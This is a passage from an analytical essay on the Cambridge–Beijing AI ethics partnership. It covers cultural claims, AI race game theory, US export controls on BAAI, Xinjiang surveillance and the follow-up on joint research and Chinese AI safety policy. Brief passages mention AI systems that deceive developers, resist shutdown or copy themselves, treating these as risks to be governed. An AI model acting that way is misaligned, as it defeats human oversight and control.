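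The 2020 paper left the effects of power and political tension mostly to future research, and said it could not consider many of the obstacles to enforcing shared rules. It did not claim to have shown that academics could overcome political conflict.

### Superintelligence

The paper discusses superintelligence only in a short passage near the end, in a section on limitations and future work. It says such systems might pose "catastrophic risks to human civilisation" if people built them without enough care. It does not use the term existential risk or cite the long-term planning clause, although that clause was the part of the Beijing AI Principles closest to the concerns of Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre. This does not mean Zeng was indifferent, since MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts him among the prominent Chinese scientists who have expressed concern about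 the deadly potential of superhuman AI.

The 2020 paper reported that expert forecasts for very advanced AI varied widely, "with most predicting decades". It said the necessary agreements might also take decades, so work on them should begin at once. That timetable looks much too long in late 2026. AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. If agreements do take that long, countries needed to start even more urgently than the paper suggested, and they may still not finish in time.

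The passage also creates a difficulty for the rest of the argument, which advised people to agree on practice without trying to agree on deeper values. A superintelligence that acted on human values would need some account of them, and the paper said this would greatly increase the importance of global consensus on those values. Otherwise, developers would have to find ways for such systems to respect values that people do not share. The paper mentioned both possibilities without explaining how either could work.

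Some cooperation on superintelligence could avoid the problem of differing values. Two governments could forbid the release of a model that deceives its developers or resists being switched off without agreeing on the good life, since neither would want to lose control of it. Such a rule would be a good candidate for an overlapping consensus, though it would not settle whose values the system should follow once people had control of it.

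## Is the real obstacle misunderstanding, or power and conflicting interests?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected academics to make progress by clearing up misunderstandings. A critic could accept all their corrections about app bans, social credit and translation and still think misunderstanding was the wrong problem to work on. Governments can use culture as cover for abuses, and rivals who understand each other may keep competing.

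### Culture as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong, who had argued in 2009 that norms shared across cultures might be too thin, returned to the subject in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). He warned that "malignant actors" could escape ethical demands by claiming that their culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good.

Suppose a city government installs facial-recognition cameras. Officials might say that local people have never cared about privacy, so the cameras wrong nobody, or that people do care about it but care more about order. Either claim could be false, or true of most residents but not of the minority that the cameras are there to watch. The officials making the claim would also benefit from it.

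Human rights are a common answer, because they are supposed to apply everywhere. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that people discussing AI governance have wrongly overlooked human rights, which are specific, internationally accepted and backed by ways of holding governments to account.

Wong was more cautious. He thought advocates of human rights in AI governance had neglected cultural differences, which human rights theorists had long taken seriously. In his view, the advocates' approach might not apply straightforwardly outside the West, and it was incomplete unless it explained what part culture should or should not play. He therefore wanted to build cultural values into it, to make it both philosophically sound and workable in practice.

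Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, writes that people in cultures that emphasise the community may not see individual rights as important, and that governments may block the enforcement of global AI rules if they regard them as a kind of colonialism. Rights language can also be too flexible. Coeckelbergh cites research showing that people have appealed to human dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

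Wong's article and the Cambridge–Beijing paper are better read as separate arguments about the same problem than as a debate. Wong criticized the human-rights approach, and his abstract does not mention the joint paper. The University of Hamburg's *New Publications* (2020) announced his article in August, three months after the joint paper came out, and *Philosophy & Technology* later printed both in the same issue.

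His objection does expose a weakness in the joint paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted countries to respect each other's approaches where common rules were unnecessary, but did not say who was entitled to speak for a culture. If governments have that right, they can make the excuses Wong described.

But the joint paper also helps to answer Wong's worry. An official can use culture as an excuse only if other people believe the culture differs in the way the official claims. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that many claims of cultural difference had little evidence. If people in China care about privacy as much as Europeans do, officials in Beijing can't credibly dismiss it as a Western concern.

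According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), states accused of arbitrary killing, slavery or genocide seldom admit it or defend it on cultural grounds. Culture matters more for rights that lack universal agreement, where countries often differ over priorities. Privacy is probably one of these, which makes Wong's worry particularly relevant to AI.

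Wong (2021), in *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong*, named the Beijing AI Principles among three Chinese texts that promise to promote the good or human well-being. He thought people were justified in worrying that such language might merely legitimise AI that strengthens state control. But he also took Chinese ethics seriously. He saw a marked difference between the emphasis of these texts and the European focus on rights, and he set out what a Confucian standard for AI would require.

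Wong based it on *datong*, or Grand Union, the Confucian ideal of a society in which rulers and subjects work for the public rather than their own gain. AI would have to serve the general public instead of particular groups, and its makers would have to act from care for everyone. Wong was making a philosophical argument and did not claim that the Chinese government follows Confucian values.

Under this standard, an official who invokes Confucius to defend a surveillance system would have to show that the system reflects care for the people it watches, including unpopular minorities. But if the government is the only judge of that, the standard will not restrain it much, and Wong's *datong* has no independent court or regulator. In *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), he was still outlining possible responses and open questions about how human rights should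 accommodate local values.

### Values that come from exchange

Wong and the Cambridge researchers both started from values that people already hold. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cites both Wong and the joint paper among works that treat culture as something to manage within an existing ethical framework. Younas proposes that shared values often form when cultures meet. An idea of fairness in AI might combine Western theories of distributive justice with Confucian harmony and Indigenous ideas of reciprocity, and differ from all of them.

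If that is right, it is a stronger argument for the Cambridge–Beijing workshops than the joint paper gave, because participants could develop new reasons together instead of only seeking an overlapping consensus between their existing ones.

Younas's evidence comes from reading Zeng's database of AI principles, which had grown from 27 documents to more than 100. Common themes include fairness, privacy, safety and long-term responsibility, and many documents refer to or echo one another. Such borrowing was a problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who wanted to show that different cultures had common ground. Younas would expect it, but drafters who simply copied fashionable words would produce the same pattern, and Younas does not trace any value to a particular exchange.

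The long-term planning clause may be a better example. Zeng took up a subject that a few Western lists had covered and combined it with his own ideas about enhanced humans and nature. But that exchange seems to have happened mainly through reading, so it is weak evidence that workshops create shared values.

Younas also questions whether other cultures need to share the Western fear of AGI as a dangerous new species. In Islamic accounts of the end times, powerful figures appear as part of a divine plan, and Confucian thinkers hold that power is safe within the right ethical relationships. Younas adds that dinosaurs came and went without a moral apocalypse. This does little to reassure anyone worried about human extinction, since humans would be the ones to die out.

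Younas does not dismiss the risks, and these traditions may well affect how people want to live with AI. But whether anyone could control a superintelligence is largely a technical question. The fear is also not only Western, since Zhou Zhihua has warned about strong AI.

### Rivals who understand each other

Younas wants cultures to meet on equal terms, but governments may have little interest in arranging this. Coeckelbergh thinks the main obstacles to global AI governance are now geopolitical. Dialogue requires people to be open and accept some vulnerability, whereas nationalist politicians want secure borders and control over their own data and technology. Even talk about values can become part of the competition. American and European leaders bring up human rights when competing with China, and China stresses social stability and rejects Western approaches.

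Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves gave some evidence for the view that the real obstacle is power and conflicting interests. They quoted an email to US defence staff in which Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote of AI that "we want to be the threat". A better translation of China's AI plan would not have changed what he wanted. They also quoted Kiron Skinner, a State Department official, who in 2019 described competition with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". Academics can usefully challenge sweeping cultural claims like hers.

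The benefit of better understanding depends on what governments want. In a simple example, two countries can each race to build powerful AI or hold back. The table gives invented scores for one country's outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| What happens | Score if the country most wants a lead | Score if it most wants safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
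| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

A country that most wants a lead does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. If the rival has the same preferences, both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when the two governments understand each other completely.

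A country that most wants safety should hold back if its rival holds back and race if its rival races. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*. Its average score from holding back is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Its average score from racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when *p* is more than 50%. If contact between experts raised *p* from 40% to 60%, the country's best choice would change from racing to holding back.

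The Cambridge approach could therefore work between governments that want safety but mistrust each other. It would do little for governments that want a lead enough to accept the danger. Governments probably want different things from different kinds of AI. A lead in industrial robots is valuable, but a lead in building a superintelligence that nobody can control is worthless. So there is more hope of cooperation on the gravest risks than in areas of ordinary competition, but only if officials believe that losing control is a real possibility.

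Governments stuck in a prisoner's dilemma could also make racing less attractive, for example by agreeing on inspections and penalties. Coeckelbergh suggests an argument for such rules that does not depend on shared morality. Thomas Hobbes thought people should accept a government because life without one would be worse for everyone, and countries could accept a few rules on AI for the same reason. Another philosopher Coeckelbergh cites extends Hobbes's argument to a world government. But governments that do not trust each other with AI are unlikely to hand control of it to a global authority, and Coeckelbergh doubts that much can be achieved without deeper political change.

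Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues largely conceded the point about power and left it to future research. They proposed steps that academics could take, and academics cannot negotiate inspections. That is a fair defence of the proposals, but it leaves open whether misunderstanding was the main obstacle.

### Export controls and the listing of BAAI

Events since 2020 mostly support the critics who emphasise power. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also added Chinese AI organisations to its Entity List, which means companies need a licence to supply them with American products or technology.

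The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to its Entity List on 25 March 2025. According to its notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI and a Beijing technology company had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by American export rules, including some goods made abroad, and the government will normally refuse it.

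The notice does not include the evidence. The law requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation threatens American interests. A committee from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote, so a mistaken listing would be hard to undo.

BAAI said the listing was a mistake and demanded that Washington reverse it. It told the South China Morning Post that it was a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that made its results openly available. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety. *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities*, in Global Times, quotes BAAI calling the decision groundless.

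These replies do not settle the matter. BAAI opened with government support, so "non-governmental" describes its legal form better than its ties to the government. An institute can publish its research and also do defence work, and a military can use published models. But the United States has not shown the public what BAAI did for the military, so outsiders cannot tell whether this listing came from a misunderstanding.

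The wider policy does not depend on the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced the listing of BAAI and dozens of other organisations, and its title states the aim. The US government had already listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019 and the computing company Inspur in 2023. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a developer of large language models, and several related companies (Federal Register, 2025). American officials were trying to slow a rival's progress, and they would probably have done so even if they had understood Chinese philosophy perfectly.

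Zhipu also denied that its listing had any factual basis. It said it already had the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). Zhipu has commercial reasons to say that, but if it is true, the controls may have damaged trust without doing much to slow Chinese AI.

The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) reported that BAAI's addition to the Entity List would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. BAAI was a useful place for foreigners to meet the people building Chinese AI. At its conference in June 2024, the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and two other leading companies discussed the path to AGI. The list restricts supplies and does not forbid conversation, but a university lawyer may still advise against working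 with a listed institute.

The listing cannot explain why the Cambridge–Beijing work faded, since the last known workshop took place more than two years earlier. Export controls also did not end all contact between the United States and China. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution continued their talks on AI and international security, although these were partly about the military uses that worried American officials. Political rivalry seems to have limited whom experts could work with and what they could achieve, without making dialogue impossible.

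### Surveillance and academic respectability

Some critics of Chinese AI governance understand it well and object to it anyway. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Risse agrees that China has no single social credit score and that local schemes vary widely, but still thinks the government is moving towards automated judgement of its citizens with few chances to appeal. Risse also says China's data laws protect people from companies but leave the state's own access to data without meaningful independent oversight.

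The gravest case is Xinjiang. Risse describes facial recognition, compulsory surveillance software on phones, DNA collection and predictive policing used against the region's Muslim minorities. AI produces risk scores that can lead to detention. United Nations human rights bodies have said that the treatment of Uyghurs and others there may amount to crimes against humanity. China's government denies the abuses and describes its policies as counter-terrorism.

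The clearest connection between the Beijing AI Principles and the allegations about Xinjiang is Megvii, a facial-recognition company that was one of BAAI's backers. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii and several other Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, saying they were implicated in repression and high-tech surveillance in Xinjiang. Megvii objected. The company does not appear by name among the endorsers of the principles, and it was not a partner in ChinUK, which opened the following month.

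There is no known evidence that Zeng or anyone at ChinUK worked on surveillance in Xinjiang, or that the joint work contributed to it. They held workshops, wrote a paper and arranged translations. The charge against Cambridge is that its name made Chinese institutions look more respectable than they deserved.

The concern about power has some merit. The joint paper quoted the Beijing AI Principles on privacy and rights as a sign of common ground. It mentioned the tracking of Uyghurs only briefly, as one of several possible causes of mistrust, along with American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal justice. A reader could conclude that China's surveillance mainly harms international relations, rather than the people in China who are subjected to it.

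The Cambridge centres are not known to have replied directly to the charge of complicity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues come closest in the joint paper, where they say that two academics can work together productively even if each strongly criticises the other's government or companies. This is a good defence of academic contact in general. But a professor in Cambridge can criticise either government at little personal risk, while a researcher at a Chinese state institute may not be able to criticise Beijing in public, so a joint paper will tend to include only what both can safely sign.

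A better defence is that Chinese institutions do not all want the same thing. MERICS found that companies, academics, local governments and the public all influenced China's approach to AI ethics, so policy did not come entirely from the top. Foreign partners might have given Zeng and others who wanted limits on AI some influence at home. Shunning them would have punished people with little say over Xinjiang and might have helped officials who cared less about ethics. But MERICS also found a large gap between Chinese principles and practice, and foreign partners' praise for the principles reduces the pressure to close it.

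Risse criticises the United States for weak regulation and the European Union for exceptions that allow surveillance in policing and migration. A university that accepted only partners from countries with clean records would have few to choose from. It could still distinguish a flawed legal system from mass persecution, and say so when announcing a partnership. Cambridge would have lost little credibility by discussing Xinjiang openly, but it might have lost its Chinese partners.

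### Could outreach make a race to AGI more likely?

People who worry about existential risk have a further reason to be careful, because a mistake in early outreach could be permanent. Persuading a government that AGI could be catastrophic may also convince it that AGI would be immensely powerful, and officials might start a race by trying to build it first. Poor outreach could also make AI safety look like a foreign attempt to hold China back. That impression would be hard to correct and could discredit the subject among the people best placed to deal with it.

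No one is known to have raised this objection against the Cambridge researchers around 2018, but the general danger is plausible. Eric Schmidt had used China's AI plan to argue that America should take the competition seriously, and a Chinese official could read Western warnings about AGI as a reason for China to do the same. The language problem adds to the danger, because a badly explained proposal for AI *anquan* might sound like a plan for national security, which could interest the military.

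However, Chinese researchers did not need Cambridge to introduce them to AGI. Tencent's AI laboratory was already pursuing it, and Zeng and Huang Tiejun had been discussing it in public. The Cambridge meetings were also small and mostly about trust and ethics, which made them unlikely to start a race but also limited what they could do to prevent one.

Working through Chinese scholars reduced the risk of seeming to lecture China. Zeng could explain AI risk in Chinese terms and had his own reasons for caring about it. That protection depended on Zeng and a few others, and would have been weaker if foreign funders had tried to recruit many people quickly. Tse had recommended local partnerships and technical workshops, which are slow but fairly easy to change if they go badly.

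Existential-risk organisations raised the political dangers too. Kumar (2019), in *FLI August, 2019 Newsletter*, introduced *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast with the China analysts Helen Toner and Elsa Kania that came out a month after the Cambridge workshop. Toner and Kania discussed Chinese–American collaboration, the Chinese technology industry's links to the military, and the government's use of AI in human rights abuses. People who wanted to cooperate with China could evidently talk about its government's abuses in public, at least when they did not have a Chinese state institute as a partner.

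There is no sign that the Cambridge work pushed China towards a race. Even in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think China was determined to race. BAAI's listing may have done more to damage the case for cooperation. The United States listed the institute even though it had taken part in safety dialogues, which it cited in its defence. A Chinese official who already doubted the value of such dialogues could now cite BAAI as evidence.

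## Were the paper's recommendations carried out?

Academics can do little about export controls or surveillance in Xinjiang. The practical proposals at the end of the 2020 paper were mostly things a university could try: joint research agendas, translations, conferences that move between continents, and exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also endorsed the Partnership on AI's call for governments to make visas easier to get.

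By late 2026 a good deal of this had happened, though usually through other people.

| Recommendation | Outcome by late 2026 | Part played by the Cambridge–Beijing group |
|---|---|---|
| Translate key documents | Plentiful English sources on Chinese AI policy and safety | A series of five texts |
| Move conferences between continents | Major meetings in Africa, Asia, South America and Australia | None known |
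| Set up exchange programmes | General scholarships continued, but the United States ended its Fulbright programme in China | None listed by ChinUK |
| Make visas easier | Tighter American rules for some Chinese researchers; easier short visits to China for many Europeans | Endorsed the idea in the paper |
| Develop joint research agendas | Several large reports with Chinese and Western contributors | Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led a programme that produced three |

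### Translation

The greatest need was for English translations of Chinese documents, because Chinese AI researchers usually read English, while few Western researchers read Chinese. For example, Tencent published a book on AI strategy in 2017 that discussed ethics and governance at length, but hardly anyone wrote about it in English.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh founded their own series in 2021. In the foreword to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, they promised important documents from several languages. The series lists five:

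- World Health Organization guidance on contact-tracing technology for COVID-19, in English and Chinese
- the 2020 paper itself, in English, Chinese and Japanese
- a report on public attitudes to facial recognition in public health, by BAAI and ChinUK, in English and Chinese
- China's national AI principles of June 2019, in English and Chinese
- the Beijing AI Principles, in English and Chinese

Zeng or his institutions contributed to every text except the health guidance. The two sets of principles already had English versions, so the facial-recognition report is the only Chinese document that the series might have introduced to English readers. This was a modest result for a project meant to help cultures learn from one another.

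Other translators did much more. The 2020 paper had praised Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing about AI. His newsletter, *ChinAI*, began in 2018 and passed 300 issues in 2025. DigiChina and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated official documents. CASI, the US Air Force's institute for studying Chinese aerospace, reposted Georgetown's translation of a Chinese state committee's ethical norms for AI because it was relevant to "CASI and our friends". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had hoped translations would build trust, but a military analyst can use the same text to study a rival. It is still worth translating, because misunderstanding China would probably make the analyst more dangerous.

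The most useful English source on AI safety in particular came from Brian Tse, who now runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. One issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*, published in late 2023, summarised new ethics-review rules, a draft standard for testing generative AI and half a dozen technical papers. Concordia AI also pointed out that the draft standard dealt with content control, discrimination and privacy but did not yet cover the dangers of the most advanced models, which a reader with only a translation of the standard could easily have missed.

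### Conferences

Moving a conference between countries makes it cheaper for local researchers to attend and spreads the burden of getting visas. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also hoped that local organisers would bring in people who would never have travelled overseas to attend. They were encouraged that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) would meet in Ethiopia in 2020 and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul in 2021, but both were held online because of the pandemic.

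The table follows these two, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), and FAccT, a leading meeting on fairness and accountability in computing.

| Year | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS | FAccT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Online | Online | Online | Barcelona |
| 2021 | Online | Online | Online | Online |
| 2022 | Online | Baltimore | New Orleans | Seoul |
| 2023 | Kigali | Honolulu | New Orleans | Chicago |
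| 2024 | Vienna | Vienna | Vancouver | Rio de Janeiro |
| 2025 | Singapore | Vancouver | San Diego and Mexico City | Athens |
| 2026 | Rio de Janeiro | Seoul | Sydney, Atlanta and Paris | Montreal |

ICLR met in Africa three years late, and ICML met in Seoul five years late. The 2020 paper had singled out "AI, Ethics, and Society", another ethics conference, as tied to the United States. That conference met in Oxford in 2022 and Madrid in 2025. NeurIPS is planned for Europe in 2027 and the western United States in 2028.

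This is close to what the paper recommended, but there is no sign that the organisers were following it. NeurIPS (2026) explained in its August newsletter that it wanted to give people around the world fair access to a very large conference. None of the meetings in the table took place in mainland China. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which the paper also mentioned, came closer. It returned to Macau in 2023 and held an additional meeting in Guangzhou in 2025.

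A dispute in March 2026 showed that moving a conference can achieve little. On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions (Caixin Global, 2026). The handbook linked to a government database that included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk (The Wire China, 2026). Two days later the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers or help run the conference. On 27 March China's largest federation of science and technology professionals announced a boycott (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*).

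NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day and apologised. Baptista reported for Reuters that the rule had widened an older ban. According to The Transmitter, the organisers blamed poor communication between the foundation and its lawyers. They had already chosen to meet in Sydney, which is easier for many Chinese researchers to reach than New Orleans, but the foundation is Californian and has to obey American law wherever the conference meets. The quick reversal suggests that the organisers did not want to lose their Chinese participants.

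### Exchanges and visas

In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues knew of only one international fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance, at the Berggruen Institute's China Center. A broader programme, the Tianxia Fellowship, included AI safety. The researchers wanted more such programmes for people early in their careers, and suggested learning from general ones such as Schwarzman Scholars, which brings foreign graduates to Tsinghua University in Beijing. By 2023 the dean of Schwarzman College was Xue Lan, one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, so a general programme could at least introduce foreign students to the field.

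ChinUK lists no exchange of students or postdocs among its joint activities. Even one postdoc moving between Beijing and Cambridge could have given the partnership their full attention.

Exchanges became politically harder soon after the paper came out on 15 May 2020. Two weeks later, President Trump barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington associated with China's military. In July he ended the Fulbright exchange programme in mainland China and Hong Kong. The Biden administration kept the entry ban. In 2021 Britain extended its security vetting of foreign students in sensitive technical subjects to include researchers.

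The American ban exempts fields with no military use, so a Chinese philosopher could probably get a visa more easily than a Chinese machine-learning engineer. But the paper recommended simpler and faster visas for both, and noted that official definitions of skilled technology work sometimes exclude ethics and governance specialists.

China relaxed some of its own entry rules in December 2023, when it began to let citizens of France, Germany and several other European countries make short visits without a visa. This helps someone giving a talk in Beijing, but not someone who wants to do a doctorate there.

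### Research with authors from both sides

The paper's ideas for joint research included comparing hopes and fears about AI across cultures, studying its effects on developing countries, and working out how to share expertise and data on AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought it might be easiest to agree on outcomes to avoid, because people everywhere value safety.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh continued to work together through a new institution, the World Internet Conference, where they lead the programme on AI safety and governance. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its founders include Alibaba, Tencent and China's national internet registry. Its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) still described Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-director of ChinUK, which was inactive by then.

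The programme's first report of 2025, on AI and sustainable development, came out in Hong Kong on 14 April, according to CRI Online's *WIC Releases Report on AI Governance* (2025). More than 30 experts had commented on the draft at a seminar in March, according to China Daily (2025). In November, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented a second report, on a global framework for AI safety, at the conference's summit in Wuzhen (China Daily (2025)).

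The third, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is much closer to the concerns of existential-risk researchers. It makes "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" one of its five categories, and includes loss of control, deception and AI that copies itself. The report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing, and says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. But it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut systems down, which are more specific measures than anything in the long-term planning clause.

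The report also assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report does not cover military AI, one of the 2020 paper's main concerns.

The work on these reports was less evenly shared than the names at the top suggest. Everyone in the writing groups for the two November reports worked at a Chinese institution or for the World Internet Conference. Foreign experts, including Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, contributed material or comments. The imbalance matters most in the conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a system centred on the United Nations and adopts the Chinese government's phrase "a community with a shared future for humankind". It criticises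 export controls as zero-sum thinking and presents Chinese regulations as a way to reduce risk. The report's emphasis is close to that of Chinese diplomacy, though a British academic could sincerely agree with all of these positions.

The fullest shared research agenda came from a different group, after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee included Tse, Xue, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, but neither Zeng nor Ó hÉigeartaigh is listed. The priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that keep working after a developer publishes a model for anyone to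 download. Tse had proposed this kind of joint technical work in 2019.

Zeng also joined 29 other authors, including Xue, Tse and Cambridge's Haydn Belfield, on a policy memo. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the international AI summits keep their focus on advanced AI. Belfield had commented on a draft of the 2020 paper, so there is a personal connection, but Oxford researchers led the memo. An earlier article, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023), had four Chinese authors out of 24 and warned of possible human extinction.

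Zeng's co-authors on technical safety research are more often based in China. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for the risks of frontier AI. All 21 authors, including Zeng and two former ChinUK research fellows, list Chinese affiliations.

Chinese and Western researchers were also cooperating on AI safety before the Cambridge partnership began. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author.

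### What rivals can safely study together

Bucknall and colleagues also tried to identify which safety topics rivals can study together. They considered four dangers: joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed verification favourably. Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. People can develop such a check without learning how to build a better model. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a partner might hide a flaw in the checking software to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people to find its flaws.

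Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also looked fairly safe, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Testing models for dangerous abilities was harder, because the techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also make it more useful, and a realistic test of cyberattacks may require secrets about a country's own defences. Shared computing facilities carry a more obvious danger, since a partner could use them to build harmful systems.

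Bucknall and colleagues compared risks but did not try to measure benefits, so the safest topics may not be the most valuable. A method for verifying limits on AI training has little immediate use if governments have not agreed to any limits, but research on such methods can help bring about an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests while they were still rivals, and this helped arms control progress.

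*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* looked for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents, read in their original languages. It found overlapping concerns about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. Both studies examine which subjects are suitable for cooperation, a question that the 2020 paper recommended people from different cultures answer together. But Bucknall and colleagues all worked at Western institutions.

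## Did concern about advanced AI reach Chinese government policy?

Zeng already advised Chinese officials, so he did not need foreign partners to reach them. On 17 June 2019, 23 days after BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, a national expert committee that included him published eight principles of its own. The last one ends with a sentence very close to the long-term planning clause. Official language about advanced AI has become much more explicit since then, and by November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal was warning that AI could threaten human survival. It is harder to tell whether the clause contributed to that change.

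### The national principles of June 2019

The expert committee, which advises the science ministry, signed the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), so the principles had official standing but were not law. The table compares the committee's sentence with the clause.

| | Long-term planning clause, 25 May | National principles, 17 June |
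|---|---|---|
| Research | "continuous research on the potential risks" | "Continue to research and anticipate potential future risks" |
| AI concerned | Augmented Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | "increasingly advanced AI" |
| Means | "strategic designs", to be considered | None |
| Aim | AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature" | AI "always moves in a direction that is beneficial to society" |

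Both texts go from research on risks to a promise that AI will always be beneficial, in nearly the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A national committee would normally need more than three weeks to agree on a text, so the two groups were probably drafting at the same time. The shared sentence could have started in BAAI's draft or the committee's, or Zeng could have suggested it to both.

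The committee wrote of "increasingly advanced AI" and did not mention AGI or superintelligence. The phrase does not commit the government to believing that either is possible, and an official could act on the sentence by studying next year's facial-recognition software. But the committee wanted people to "ensure" that AI stays beneficial, while BAAI's drafters had asked them only to consider designs for it, though neither group made anyone responsible for the work.

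The committee put the sentence at the end of a principle called "Agile governance", which begins with respecting the "natural laws of AI development" and promoting innovation. The committee treated research on future risks as part of managing growth, and did not suggest that the risks might be a reason to limit growth.

### From research to human control, 2021–2024

In 2021 the same committee, under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, issued ethical norms for AI that went further, calling on people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". This requires a result, so a developer who carefully studied a dangerous system and then lost control of it would have failed to meet it. But the phrase isn't specific to AGI, and a bank that lets a clerk overrule its lending software might also meet the requirement.

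Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) treat the 2021 norms as the first time concern about catastrophic risks appeared significantly in Chinese policy. They wrote their study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, after dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They trace the concern itself to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They do not discuss the June 2019 sentence, perhaps because it asked only for research. If that sentence counts, the first official sign of concern came two years earlier, from the same committee.

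China's binding rules from these years mostly addressed issues other than advanced AI, and concern about losing control of AI remained in documents without penalties. The government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required generative AI providers to assess their systems for safety. According to Singer and colleagues, those assessments were mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content. The final 2023 regulation was milder than the draft and gave equal weight to development and safety, because the leadership wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

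In July 2024, the Party leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social plans for the next five years. Singer and colleagues call this the most authoritative endorsement of AI safety as a priority up to that point.

The leadership did not specify which dangers it meant. It listed the goal with public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests large-scale harm, but the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on whether large general-purpose models are controllable. Officials could evidently interpret the goal differently, and the Chinese word *anquan*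 again left open whether they meant safety or security.

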